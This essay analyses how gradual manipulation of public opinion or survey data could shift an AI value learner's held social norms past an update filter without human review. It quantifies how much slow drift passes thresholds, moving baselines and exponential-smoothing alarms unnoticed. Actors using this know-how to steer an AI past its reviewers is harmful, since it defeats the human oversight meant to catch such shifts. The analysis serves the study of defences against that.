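# Shifting social norms by small steps that an AI's update rules let through

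## How an AI system might decide that a social norm has changed

A social norm is a shared standard of what is acceptable, required or forbidden in a group. Norms cover small things, such as whether guests take off their shoes, and large ones, such as what an employer may know about employees' private lives. They change, sometimes within a few years. An AI system that advises people or acts for them relies on some model of these norms, and its designers have to decide whether and how to update that model when the norms change. One option is a *value learner*, an AI system that estimates human norms or preferences from data, such as surveys or people's ratings of its answers, and acts on the estimate.

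Anyone who can change a social norm, or the data about it, can also change the values of an AI system that keeps up with society's norms. A patient and organised actor might do so in steps too small to attract scrutiny. How far such an actor could get depends on the system's rule for accepting changes.

Stating a rule exactly requires a number. A *norm score* measures how acceptable people find a practice, on a scale from 0 to 100. In its simplest version, it is the percentage of people who accept the practice. If 30 percent of a population think an employer may read the private messages staff send on work phones, that practice scores 30. The score measures only acceptance, so even a cruel practice can score 90.

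### The Overton window

A value learner would be tracking what political writers call the *Overton window*, the range of positions that a society's mainstream treats as acceptable at a given time. Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a Michigan think tank, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. In an account for the center, his colleague Joseph Lehman recalls that Overton began by ordering the possible policies on a topic from more free to less free. Only part of that range is politically safe at any one time. According to the center, politicians generally stay within that part because they risk losing popular support outside it. Lehman built a presentation around the idea after Overton died in 2003, and he and his colleagues gave it his name.

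Lehman argues that think tanks and campaigners shift the window, while lawmakers detect where it is and move to fit it, contrary to the common belief that lawmakers shift it themselves. A value learner's role would be roughly similar to the lawmaker's. But a lawmaker often knows who is lobbying and why, and can decide that a fashionable idea is wrong, whereas a simple value learner has only its readings and its update rule.

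The window covers all the positions on a topic, while a norm score applies to a single practice, and no particular score marks the window's edge. The commentator Joshua Treviño later described an idea as moving through the window in six stages, from "unthinkable" to "policy". A rising norm score is a crude measure of movement through those stages.

### Why a system should neither freeze norms nor follow every swing

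Recording today's norms and never updating them would be an AI system's simplest defence against manipulation, but its advice would get worse as norms improved. For example, campaigners spent decades changing American attitudes to drunk driving, according to the Mackinac Center, and all 50 states now have tough penalties that no politician could propose weakening without being unpopular. A system with its norms fixed before that campaign would still treat driving home drunk as a forgivable lapse, even if it worked exactly as designed. The design of ProgressGym, a benchmark built on historical texts, takes into account this danger of locking in the morals of one period. Developers seem to accept the point too. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to recognise that "our collective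 moral knowledge is still evolving".

Acting on every new reading is no better, because readings move for reasons unrelated to norms. Suppose that 30 percent of a country accept a practice and that a pollster asks 1,000 people at random. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points, so roughly 95 polls in 100 will land between 27 and 33 percent even if opinion hasn't changed. Some people also give different answers to the same moral question on different days, and a single scandal can push a score up or down for a month. A system that acted on all of these movements might help an employer read staff messages in March, refuse in June and help again in September. It would also be easy to manipulate, since one well-timed burst of publicity or one batch of fake survey responses would be enough to change its behavior.

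### The update filter

A system between these extremes updates only after a change has passed certain tests, which make up the *update filter*. Until then, the value learner keeps acting on its *held norm*, which may differ from the latest reading from the population. The filter below is an illustration assembled from four familiar parts of polling and control engineering.

The *persistence requirement* is the test of whether a change has lasted a set time. It guards against mistaking a passing mood or an unlucky sample for a new norm. With the poll of 1,000 people above, the chance that a reading comes out more than 3 points too high is about 1 in 50 for a single reading and about 1 in 2,700 for two independent readings in a row. These figures assume random errors. If a pollster reaches the wrong people every time, waiting does not correct the mistake. Waiting also means that a real and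 welcome change reaches the system late.

The *breadth requirement* tests whether a change appears in enough separate groups, such as regions or age bands. It guards against mistaking a strong change in one part of society for a change in the whole. If one of five equal groups moves from 30 to 45 and the others stay put, the overall score rises from 30 to 33, and the average alone doesn't show that four fifths of the population haven't moved. The result of the test depends heavily on who defines the groups. If a change must appear in four of the five groups, any two groups can block it, but a single group can't, even when the change would hurt that group most.

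*Hysteresis* means requiring stronger evidence to change a held norm than to keep it. Thermostats work this way. A heater that switched on below 20 degrees and off above 20 degrees would click on and off all evening, so engineers have it switch on at 19, say, and off at 21. A norm can hover around a dividing line in the same way, and hysteresis stops the system from flipping back and forth by keeping the held norm when the evidence is mixed. It is easily confused with persistence, which concerns how long a change has lasted.

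The last element is the *review threshold*, the size of change above which people must examine an update before the system adopts it. It guards against large errors that pass every automatic test, such as those caused by a corrupted data feed or a reworded survey question. It also leaves large moral changes, including real ones, to human judgment. Designers could set the threshold at zero and have people examine every update, but that would take a lot of labour. A system that tracked 2,000 practices in 50 countries every quarter would produce up to 400,000 possible updates a year, most of them tiny. Any threshold above zero reduces this work by letting small changes through without human review.

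### A worked example

In the example of the employer who reads private messages on work phones, the norm score and the held norm both start at 30. Pollsters survey five groups of equal size every quarter, and each group also starts at 30. At the end of each quarter, the system follows three steps.

1. It finds the level that the score reached in both of the last two quarters. If both readings lie above the held norm, this is the lower of the two. If both lie below, it is the higher. In any other case the held norm stays where it is.
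2. It checks that at least four of the five groups reached that level in both quarters.
3. It compares the level with the held norm. If the difference is 3 points or less, the system adopts the new level at once. If the difference is more than 3 points, human reviewers decide, and the old held norm stays in force until they do.

Let *h* be the held norm and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the last two readings. When both readings fall on the same side of *h*, the candidate level *c* is whichever is closer to *h*. The system adopts *c* without review if there are enough groups and *c* differs from *h* by at most 3. It then sets *h* to *c*, so the next change is measured from the new norm.

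| What happens (held norm 30) | Last two readings | Level reached in both | Groups at that level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scandal moves opinion for one quarter | 38, 30 | none above 30 | – | Held norm stays at 30 |
| One group jumps to 45, the rest stay at 30 | 33, 33 | 33 | 1 of 5 | Held norm stays at 30 |
| All groups become slightly more accepting | 32, 33 | 32 | 5 of 5 | Held norm becomes 32, no review |
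| All groups become slightly less accepting | 28, 26 | 28 | 5 of 5 | Held norm becomes 28, no review |
| All groups become much more accepting | 38, 39 | 38 | 5 of 5 | Reviewers decide |

This design produces hysteresis without a separate step, because it keeps the held norm by default. The norm stays the same if one reading goes up and one goes down, or if three groups are for a change and two are against. A stricter version could also ignore any move smaller than, say, one point.

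The example uses these numbers only because they make the arithmetic easy. Real groups would not all start at 30, so a practical version would have to measure each group's change from its own starting point. The example also treats every reading as exact, except where it discusses noise.

### How developers revise their published values

The leading developers write down the values they want their models to have, and people revise the text. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier constitution, a list of standalone principles, with a long document that explains the reasons behind the values. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic calls it a "living document". The company sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and it promises to keep the current version online. Askell and colleagues expect important changes and concede that parts of their present thinking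 may later look deeply wrong.

OpenAI more often revises its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The document first appeared in 2024, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026, on matters ranging from the authority of different instructions to conversations with teenagers. Any employee can propose a change, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and a broad group from several departments approves the final text. Most changes start from public feedback, problems that staff notice in testing, new safety policies or new products. OpenAI says it wants the document to evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target", and an update filter is meant to strike the same balance.

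OpenAI came fairly close to measuring social norms in *Collective alignment* (2025). Researchers recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, to rank four possible answers to each of a set of prompts on contested matters. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and on average people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In one version of the procedure, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and selected the drafts that brought it closer to the participants' views. This resembles the update step of a value learner, but OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring others and setting the rest aside. The survey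 covered a broad group of people only once, so it could not show whether their views persisted, and OpenAI acknowledges that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time.

When OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026, it added a principle on following relevant social norms, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports from the change log. The new text also warns against getting ahead of society. According to a passage quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". A model under these instructions should follow current norms without predicting future ones, so it needs some way to tell when a norm has changed.

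Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule like the update filter for deciding when a norm has changed. OpenAI's account of its revision process and Anthropic's announcement include no waiting period, no number of groups that must agree and no size of change that triggers a special review. The filter is only a possible design, so its weaknesses are not evidence of a flaw in Claude or ChatGPT. Some existing practices do resemble parts of it. OpenAI is less likely to adopt a change the higher it falls in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions, which works like hysteresis for the most basic rules. It also holds that more consequential changes need more deliberation, which is a review threshold without a number. Askell and colleagues want Claude to keep a "strong prior toward conventional, expected behavior", but that governs what the model does in a particular case and does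 not specify how to decide when a convention has changed. People approve every revision to the Spec's text, so the review threshold there is in effect zero. A model's behaviour can still change without a revision, because training sometimes teaches it things not intended in the Spec. OpenAI then adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec to bring the two back into line.

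## What a campaign of small steps is, and the argument that it works

Suppose an employers' association wants AI systems to help companies read the private messages that staff send on work phones. Human reviewers would probably reject a jump in the held norm from 30 to 60. The association could instead try to move public opinion, or the survey data, to 33, wait for the system to adopt that level without review, then aim for 36, and so on.

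This would be a *salami campaign*, a sequence of changes that meets four conditions:

1. Each step passes the update filter.
2. Someone directs the steps towards an end.
3. Reviewers would have refused the total change if it had come all at once.
4. Each accepted step becomes the standard against which the system judges the next.

An actor can direct the steps without a timetable. Taking whatever small gains come up, always in the same direction, is as much a campaign as following a twenty-step plan. It is harder to establish whether reviewers would have refused the total change, because that review never happened. This condition refers to the reviewers at the start, since the views of people reviewing the change years later may have shifted along with everyone else's. Whether the last condition holds depends on the system's design. If the system measured every step from the original 30,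 the association's second step, to 36, would already go to reviewers.

### Rákosi, Schelling and the origin of the term

The name comes from Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communists as they took power after the Second World War. In *How we took over Hungary*, an address to party members, Rákosi (1952) explained how the Communists, with 17 percent of the vote in 1945, had overcome the Smallholders' Party, which had won 56 percent. They weighed the likely reaction to each demand and, where they could, began with modest claims so that their opponents wouldn't unite. They first asked for government control of the banks and later for nationalisation of the largest ones. The state took over industry in four or five phases over several years. The party discussed its final aim, a dictatorship of the proletariat, only at its own meetings, because it would have alarmed its coalition partners.

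In the English translation of the address, "salami tactics" refers to the way the Communists made the Smallholders expel their own members, slice by slice, including 21 deputies in March 1946. TIME magazine, reporting on the printed version in 1952, quoted Rákosi as applying the phrase to "demanding a little more each day", and this wider meaning is the one that lasted.

Hungary is weak evidence that small steps escape notice. The Smallholders expelled the 21 deputies after more than 40,000 workers had demonstrated in Budapest, and Soviet troops were in the country. The Communists also insisted on controlling the state security service from its first day, rather than taking it over in small steps. Their opponents could see much of what was happening but were too weak to stop it.

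The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), applies the idea to military threats. He illustrates the tactic with a child told not to go in the water, who sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling argues that most commitments have a threshold below which they don't operate. For example, no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. If no sharp line separates a minor trespass from a serious one, an intruder can start below the threshold, go further "by imperceptible degrees", and call any step that meets resistance an accident. Schelling notes that the threshold is usually unclear, but in an update filter it is an exact number, which an attacker might learn.

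The tactic can fail. In Schelling's view, the Soviet Union pushed its luck in Cuba for a long time without realising that American patience had a limit. He suggests that a country can discourage probing if it has a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't need to. A developer might apply this by sending a few small updates to reviewers at random, although that is an inference from deterrence theory, not a tested method.

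*Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the Texas National Security Review, uses game theory to work out when the tactic should appeal to a state. In its model, a state makes a small gain and its rival either accepts the loss or retaliates. The rival accepts when retaliating would do it more harm than losing the influence it could expect to save, now and later. A state is therefore most likely to use the tactic when retaliation would do the rival a lot of harm, the gain is easy to make and hard to reverse, the rival doesn't fear further moves, and further moves are in fact possible. The article illustrates these conditions with the American annexation of Florida and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine. The rival in the model sees each step clearly and decides that it isn't worth a fight. Small steps can get past an automatic filter without any inattention or reluctance to fight,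 because the filter can measure a step exactly and still let it through.

### Related ideas and borderline cases

*Creeping normality* is the process by which people come to accept a large change because it arrives gradually. It needs no planner.

In a *slippery slope*, one decision makes a later, less welcome decision more likely. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) gives an invented example in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. Half of a country's voters own guns, and 80 percent of them oppose a ban on handguns. Among the other half, 75 percent support the ban, so it would lose by 52.5 percent to 47.5. The legislature then requires gun buyers to take expensive training, and over the years the share of voters who own guns falls to 40 percent. A ban would now win by 53 percent to 47, although opinion within each group is the same as before. A salami campaign doesn't need earlier steps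 to make later ones easier. Moving the score from 33 to 36 may be just as hard as moving it from 30 to 33, and the campaign still works because the filter now measures from 33. The two ideas overlap, though, because Volokh counts people's tolerance of small changes as one kind of slippery slope.

A *foot-in-the-door* request is a small favour someone asks for in the hope of getting a larger one later. It relies on changing the person who agrees, who may feel committed after saying yes once. A salami campaign differs because its steps can all stay small and the update filter applies the same test every time.

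Volokh describes how law can drift without a plan. Judges who apply a vague rule in good faith sometimes extend it a little, and because they habitually present their decisions as following precedent, they may persuade themselves that the rule was always that broad. After enough cases, the law can reach a point that no court would have jumped to. This isn't a salami campaign, because nobody directed it. But an update filter would treat the drift exactly as it treats a campaign, because it receives scores and no information about motives. A safeguard based only on the size of changes will therefore stop innocent drift too.

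A reform movement may announce its aim and then pursue it gradually. In 1991 Barbara Fass, the mayor of Stockton, California, told ABC News that gun control had to come one step at a time, and described a ban on military-style semi-automatic weapons as the first step. An open movement still counts as a salami campaign if reviewers would have refused its final aim at the start, because the definition doesn't require secrecy. Nor does the label imply that a campaign is wrong, and some reforms that people now admire may well qualify. Openness gives opponents a chance to see where the steps are leading, which Rákosi's party avoided by discussing its aim only in its own meetings.

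Several actors may also push the same way without coordinating. A company that sells monitoring software, a bank worried about fraud and a politician worried about leaks might each argue for slightly more access to staff messages. If none of them is aiming for the combined change, the result is creeping normality, even though each is lobbying. It becomes a campaign when one of them sees where the separate changes are leading and pushes for the missing steps. This fits the account in *Salami Tactics*, in which leaders need broad ambitions but no advance plan, and early successes can make later ones possible.

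### Why people let small changes pass

Volokh's main example of tolerance for small changes is a proposed ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, and nobody claims that the ban by itself would have much effect on gun rights or gun crime, so most voters don't care. Volokh considers this reasonable because people have limited time for politics and do better to spend it on large proposals. The press adds to this indifference because journalists would generally rather cover a big or new change than the sixth or seventh step in a series.

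Voters who haven't studied a small change often defer to politicians, newspapers or interest groups they generally trust. Others stay quiet because they don't want to seem extreme or petty, and legislators give way on small matters to get something they want more. An organised actor can use all of this, since deference helps the side that elite institutions support and apathy helps the side that cares more.

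Volokh argues from examples and doesn't measure how strong these effects are. He also gives examples in which one large change may be easier to make than several small ones. If some voters oppose every tax rise, a government may find it easier to raise a rate from 20 to 40 percent in one fight than in ten fights over 2 points each. On a subject as heated as abortion, five small changes may attract more press coverage in total than one large change. He describes this kind of slope as plausible but far from certain.

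A review threshold makes a rule of the same practice of saving attention by ignoring small changes, and for any one small change the rule is probably right. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog that Volokh founded, suggests that people who take slippery slopes seriously may need to rethink the habit of not objecting to small burdens.

### The argument and the objections to it

The argument that a salami campaign can defeat an update filter has four premises:

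1. The filter tests each step separately.
2. It compares each step with the current held norm.
3. It keeps no record of the total change.
4. An actor can produce enough steps that are small enough to pass.

If all four premises are true, the filter doesn't limit the total shift. In the worked example, 20 steps of 3 points would take the held norm from 30 to 90, and the only limit is the end of the scale. That conclusion follows from the example's rules, but its relevance to a real system depends on whether the premises hold there.

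Even if the filter tests each step separately, the people around it may consider the steps together. According to *Salami Tactics*, the more often and more brazenly a state makes small gains, the more likely its rivals are to suspect a larger ambition and resist. Journalists, rival campaigners or the developer's own staff might similarly notice that the held norm for reading staff messages had risen nine times in a row. To notice this, someone would have to read the long list of updates, and if Volokh is right about the sixth or seventh step, interest would fade as the series went on.

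A defender of the filter could say that a value learner exists to make comparisons with the current norm, since what people thought five years ago has no special authority. This is a good reason to let held norms change, but a weaker reason to compare only with the current norm, especially when an organised actor may have helped to produce it.

Keeping a record would be easy, since old values take little space to store and the persistence requirement already requires the filter to use data from two quarters. But a record would not solve the problem by itself. It has no effect until some rule or person uses it, and people can misread a series even when they can see all of it. Volokh imagines a judge who finds four earlier decisions, each close to the next, and quickly concludes that they reflect one dominant rule. The same judge would look much harder at a single decision far from the others.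 A long row of small updates might reassure a reviewer in the same way.

The most doubtful premise is that the employers' association can keep producing steps. For each one, it has to move opinion in at least four of the five groups and hold it there for two quarters while its opponents campaign against it. Faking the data might be easier, but the association would have to fake it consistently across groups. Some subjects also have natural breaks. Schelling's intruder needs a smooth gradation from minor trespass to major affront, which a norm score always provides because it is a number, but public debate may not. A rise that nobody minded at 35 might meet fierce resistance near 50, when a minority view is about to become the majority's.

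Finally, the argument shows what the filter permits, which may differ greatly from what is likely to happen. If each of 20 steps had an independent 90 percent chance of success, all 20 would succeed on the first attempt only about 12 percent of the time. But a failed step need not end the campaign. As long as opinion doesn't fall back, the held norm stays where the last successful step left it, and the actor can try again.

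### The self-torturer

A well-known puzzle in philosophy shows how a series of acceptable choices can lead to a result the chooser rejects. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), Warren Quinn imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may move it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn the dial back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, so he seems to have a good reason to take the money every week. But settings far apart feel very different, and by setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give all the money back to return to 0.

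Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that the case as described is contradictory. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, setting 1,000 would feel like setting 0. At least one step must therefore make a difference, if only to how often the man would describe his pain as slight or severe. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that such an argument removes the puzzle. The man may care only about how he feels at the moment, and a smoker can face the same problem even though it doesn't depend on what he can notice. If each cigarette carries the same small risk of cancer, the next one always looks worth smoking, even though a lifetime of smoking does not.

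An update filter avoids the dispute over what is noticeable, because it measures each 3-point step exactly. It is closer to a second version of the puzzle, in which the man can sometimes feel the increase but treats it as too small to matter. Voorhoeve and Binmore trace this to a common shortcut in which people ignore any respect in which two options are similar and decide on the others. The psychologist Amos Tversky used the shortcut to lead people into circular preferences. In an example adapted from his work, three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer who ignores one-point gaps in intelligence will choose the first applicant over the second, and the second over the third, because of their experience. But the first and third are two points apart in intelligence, so the employer takes that gap into account and picks the third. Similarly,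 under a review threshold of 3 points, 30 and 33 count as close enough, and so do 33 and 36, but 30 and 36 do not.

Quinn's remedy is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. The equivalent for a value learner would be a rule, set at the start, that the held norm for reading staff messages may not pass, say, 45 without review, however small the last step.

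White (2015) replies in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that this can't explain what goes wrong when someone never makes a plan. A man who moves up to 1,000 without a plan has broken no resolution, but he has surely made a mistake. White says his mistake is judging each setting only against the one just before it, a "shifting baseline". The man should move up only if the step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, whether or not he made one. By the same reasoning, a developer who never set a limit couldn't excuse a bad outcome by pointing out that every update had followed the rules.

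Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that the fault lies in the series as a whole, and that no single choice in it need be irrational. If they are right, reviewers could examine every update in a campaign of small steps, approve each on its merits, and still end up with a norm they would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once.

The comparison with norms fails in one important respect, because the self-torturer's preferences stay the same and at setting 1,000 he wants to go back. A society whose score has risen from 30 to 90 may be content, either because it has learned something or because the campaign has changed what people want. White's rule doesn't apply when relevant circumstances have changed in ways the person couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and a society may revise its norms for that reason. A stopping point chosen years earlier could then block a change that people had good reason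 to make.

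## Why a moving baseline lets slow change through

Suppose that acceptance of employers reading staff messages rises by 1 point every quarter, because of a campaign or for some other reason. After the first quarter, the last two readings are 30 and 31. Only the second is above the held norm, so the norm stays at 30. After the second quarter, the readings are 31 and 32, and the held norm becomes 31. From then on it rises by 1 point a quarter, one quarter behind opinion. After ten years, opinion stands at 70 and the held norm at 69. The system has made 39 updates, each a third of the size the review threshold allows, and no person has examined any of them.

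If opinion instead jumped from 30 to 70 in one quarter and stayed there, the next survey would confirm the jump and the system would send the full 40-point change to reviewers.

The two cases differ because the worked example uses a *moving baseline*, a reference point that the system resets to the current norm after each update. During a steady rise, the new level is always one quarter's movement above the held norm, so the threshold limits only the speed of change. Any steady rise of up to 3 points a quarter passes, and at that speed the held norm rises 40 points in under four years. The persistence requirement only delays the rise by a quarter, and the breadth requirement has no effect if all the groups move together.

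### Learners that discount old data

Many learning systems have no held norm that changes in separate steps. They keep a running estimate and move it part of the way towards each new reading. If *m* is the estimate, *r* the new reading and *a* a fraction between 0 and 1, the rule is:

new *m* = *m* + *a*(*r* − *m*)

With *a* = 0.5, an estimate of 30 and a reading of 34 give a new estimate of 32. The latest reading accounts for half of the estimate, the one before it for a quarter, the one before that for an eighth, and so on. Forecasters call this method exponential smoothing. In the teaching notes *Forecasting with moving averages*, Nau (2014) interprets *a* as the share of each surprise that the forecaster attributes to a lasting change rather than a one-off event.

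Designers could add an alarm that calls in reviewers whenever a new reading differs from the estimate by more than *d* points. It would catch a sudden jump. To see what happens under slow drift, let *g* be the gap between a new reading and the estimate just before the update. The update closes a fraction *a* of the gap and leaves (1 − *a*)*g*. By the next quarter the reading has risen by a further *v* points, so:

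next *g* = (1 − *a*)*g* + *v*

The gap stops growing when *g* = (1 − *a*)*g* + *v*, which gives *g* = *v*/*a*. If the estimate starts level with opinion, the gap climbs towards *v*/*a* and never passes it. With *a* = 0.5 and a rise of 1 point a quarter, the gap is 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and it approaches 2.

The alarm therefore does not go off whenever *v* is below *a* times *d*. With *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 3, drift of up to 1.5 points a quarter passes, enough to move a norm from 30 to 90 in ten years. The filter in the worked example adopts the whole of each confirmed change, so it behaves like the extreme case *a* = 1 and lets through 3 points a quarter.

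The estimate's lag gives a more intuitive way to reach the same formula. Nau shows that the readings behind an exponentially smoothed estimate have an average age of 1/*a* periods, and that the estimate trails a trend by about that long. If a quantity moves *v* points a quarter, an estimate that is 1/*a* quarters out of date is *v*/*a* points behind.

A more sophisticated forecasting method can make this alarm worse. One extension of exponential smoothing also estimates the current trend and adds it to each forecast. A fast rise can still set off the alarm at the start, before the trend estimate catches up. But if the rise stays perfectly steady, the forecast errors shrink to zero and the alarm stops while the norm keeps moving. Anyone who checked the estimated trend could still see the rise, but an alarm based on forecast errors doesn't use that estimate.

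### The trade-off between hiding drift and lagging behind

A designer might respond by choosing a small *a*. With *a* = 0.1, a rise of 1 point a quarter would open a gap of more than 3 points in the fourth quarter and set off the alarm. But a learner this slow would need 22 quarters, or five and a half years, to absorb 90% of a real, sudden change in opinion.

The table gives the calculation for four learners with the alarm set at 3 points. The last column shows each setting's typical error size when Nau used it to forecast an example series of about 100 readings, measured in that series' own units.

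| Fraction *a* | Fastest drift that stays silent (points a quarter) | Total over ten years (points) | Quarters to absorb nine tenths of a sudden change | Typical error on Nau's series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 12 | 22 | 106 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 24 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 36 | 7 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60 | 4 | 101 |

Nau regards the settings from 0.2 to 0.5 as about equally good, because their errors barely differ. Yet a learner set to 0.5 would let through two and a half times as much silent drift as one set to 0.2. A developer who chose *a* only by testing forecasts could therefore make an important security decision almost by accident. Nau's series is not about social norms, though, and the best setting for norms might be easier to identify.

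The gap formula also appears in work on AI and social change, where the main worry is the lag. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, models people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant estimates its user's values with an exponentially smoothed average, which settles *v*/*a* behind the user under constant drift. The assistant also pulls the user back towards their own earlier values. In simulations of sudden social change, people took much longer to adapt when this pull was strong and the assistant learned slowly.

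As one remedy, Tomašev and colleagues explore making the assistant learn faster when its user's norms have diverged from society's, but they warn that rapid adjustment may make the system oscillate. By the formula above, faster learning also lets faster drift occur without triggering an alarm. Their model includes no manipulator, so this drawback doesn't appear in their results.

Engineers who monitor machines and data streams face a similar choice. Many of their detectors compare two stretches of data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of such methods, finds that short stretches are better for catching sudden change but may miss gradual change. In the gradual-drift test of *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions, a simulated machine deteriorates over 200 steps. At first it behaves almost normally, so detectors that look for individual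 outliers miss the change, and detectors that add up changes have an advantage. Security researchers have also found that gradual manipulation can shift detectors that retrain on recent data. The results vary by detector, and *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes a lack of consistent comparisons between types.

### Language models that follow changing preferences

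In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) modified direct preference optimisation to discount older comparisons. Direct preference optimisation is a common method that trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The ordinary version gives comparisons the same weight regardless of age. Their version, non-stationary direct preference optimisation, multiplies a comparison's weight by a number below 1 for every step of its age. At 0.95, the value in several of their experiments, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

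One test of the method on gradual change used survey questions on global issues. Over 100 steps, the preferred answers moved from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The discounting model identified the currently preferred answer more than 60 percent of the time, compared with around 55 percent for methods that ignore the age of the data. In another test, the preferences shifted gradually from helpfulness to safety, and the discounting model led by more than 10 percentage points.

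These tests measure how well a model keeps up with drift, whatever caused it. They include no alarm to detect drift and no organised actor driving it. But a model that follows a gradual change from American to German opinion would presumably follow a campaign just as well if it shifted opinion at the same speed.

Son and colleagues split the model's error into two parts that mirror the trade-off in the table. One comes from having too little relevant data and the other from preferences having moved. Their formula for the discount balances the two, and discounts old data faster when the designer expects more total drift. A campaigner could take advantage of this by making preferences look volatile, which would give the designer a reason to choose a faster learner that lets faster drift go unnoticed.

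The method trains a model once, on a stored record, so the baseline moves only if the developer repeats the training on newer data. Training also penalises the model for straying from a reference model. If the developer kept the same reference model each time, this penalty would partly hold the baseline in place, but if each new model became the reference for the next, the baseline could keep moving. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes training that combines current preferences with a term that ties the model to earlier aligned versions. How firmly this resists slow drift would also depend on how old those versions are.

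More recent learners discount old data selectively. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a system that chooses which of 21 language models' answers to show each user. When its prediction error exceeds the recent average for that user, the system becomes less certain about the features involved and keeps its confidence in the rest. If a user starts to prefer longer answers, it therefore keeps what it has learned about their preference for accuracy. When preferences changed moderately, the system scored 3 to 10 percentage points higher than methods that discount all old data equally.

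The *PEARL* experiments flip preferences abruptly. Slow, steady drift might be harder for the system to handle, because its baseline, the average miss, also moves. If every miss is about as large as the last, none of them stands out. This follows from the rule, but the experiments didn't test it.

Some learning systems are designed to ignore slow change. The system in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) learns from a person who scores its behaviour as it acts. People's standards drift as they score, so the system compares only scores given within the same five seconds and treats any difference below 5 percent of the scale as no preference. This makes sense when the drift is a nuisance and the task stays the same. But the designers of a value learner may want it to notice a slow drift in standards.

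### Why a lower threshold isn't enough

Setting the alarm lower would slow a campaign but wouldn't stop it. With the alarm at 1 point, a learner with *a* = 0.5 still misses drift of up to half a point a quarter, or 20 points in ten years.

Lowering the threshold from 3 points to 1 would also give reviewers more false alarms than they could handle. Ordinary variation in measured judgments sets a *noise floor*, below which nobody can tell a real change from chance. If acceptance stayed at 30 percent and each quarter's poll covered 1,000 people, sampling error alone would put the result more than 3 points from the baseline in about 7 percent of quarters, and more than 1 point from it in about 55 percent. If every practice behaved this way, a system that tracked 2,000 practices in 50 countries would produce about 7,000 false alarms a quarter with the 3-point threshold and about 55,000 with the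 1-point threshold.

Noise also causes trouble for the campaigner, because inexact readings can set off the alarm even when the drift is slow. With polls of 1,000 people and an alarm threshold of 3 points, a rise of 1 point a quarter would set off the alarm about 11 times in ten years, compared with about 3 times if opinion didn't change. But a reviewer who examined each alarm separately would find a reading only slightly above the latest estimate, and could reasonably attribute it to chance.

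Larger polls reduce sampling error, but halving it takes four times as many people. To lower the alarm threshold from 3 points to 1 without causing more false alarms, pollsters would have to question 9,000 people per practice each quarter instead of 1,000. For a threshold of 0.3 points, they would need 100,000.

In their survey of methods for detecting change in data streams, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) explain why a real change can always be too small to detect, however much data is available. They therefore concentrate on limiting false alarms and accept some missed changes, partly because very mild drift usually does less harm. That is sensible when changes don't build on each other, but in a salami campaign the mild changes all move in the same direction, and the harm comes from their total.

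### How steady people's moral answers are

A value learner that asks the same people repeatedly has to deal with people contradicting their earlier answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem with fewer than 50 participants per study. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed with a much larger experiment.

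In the study, members of the public decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, their number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Sessions were about two days apart on average. The analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

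On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated pairs between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often when some facts favoured one patient and some favoured the other than when nearly all the facts favoured the same patient. People who weighed more of the facts also changed their answers more often, as did people who took longer to decide, although the link with time was weaker. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes aren't just random noise.

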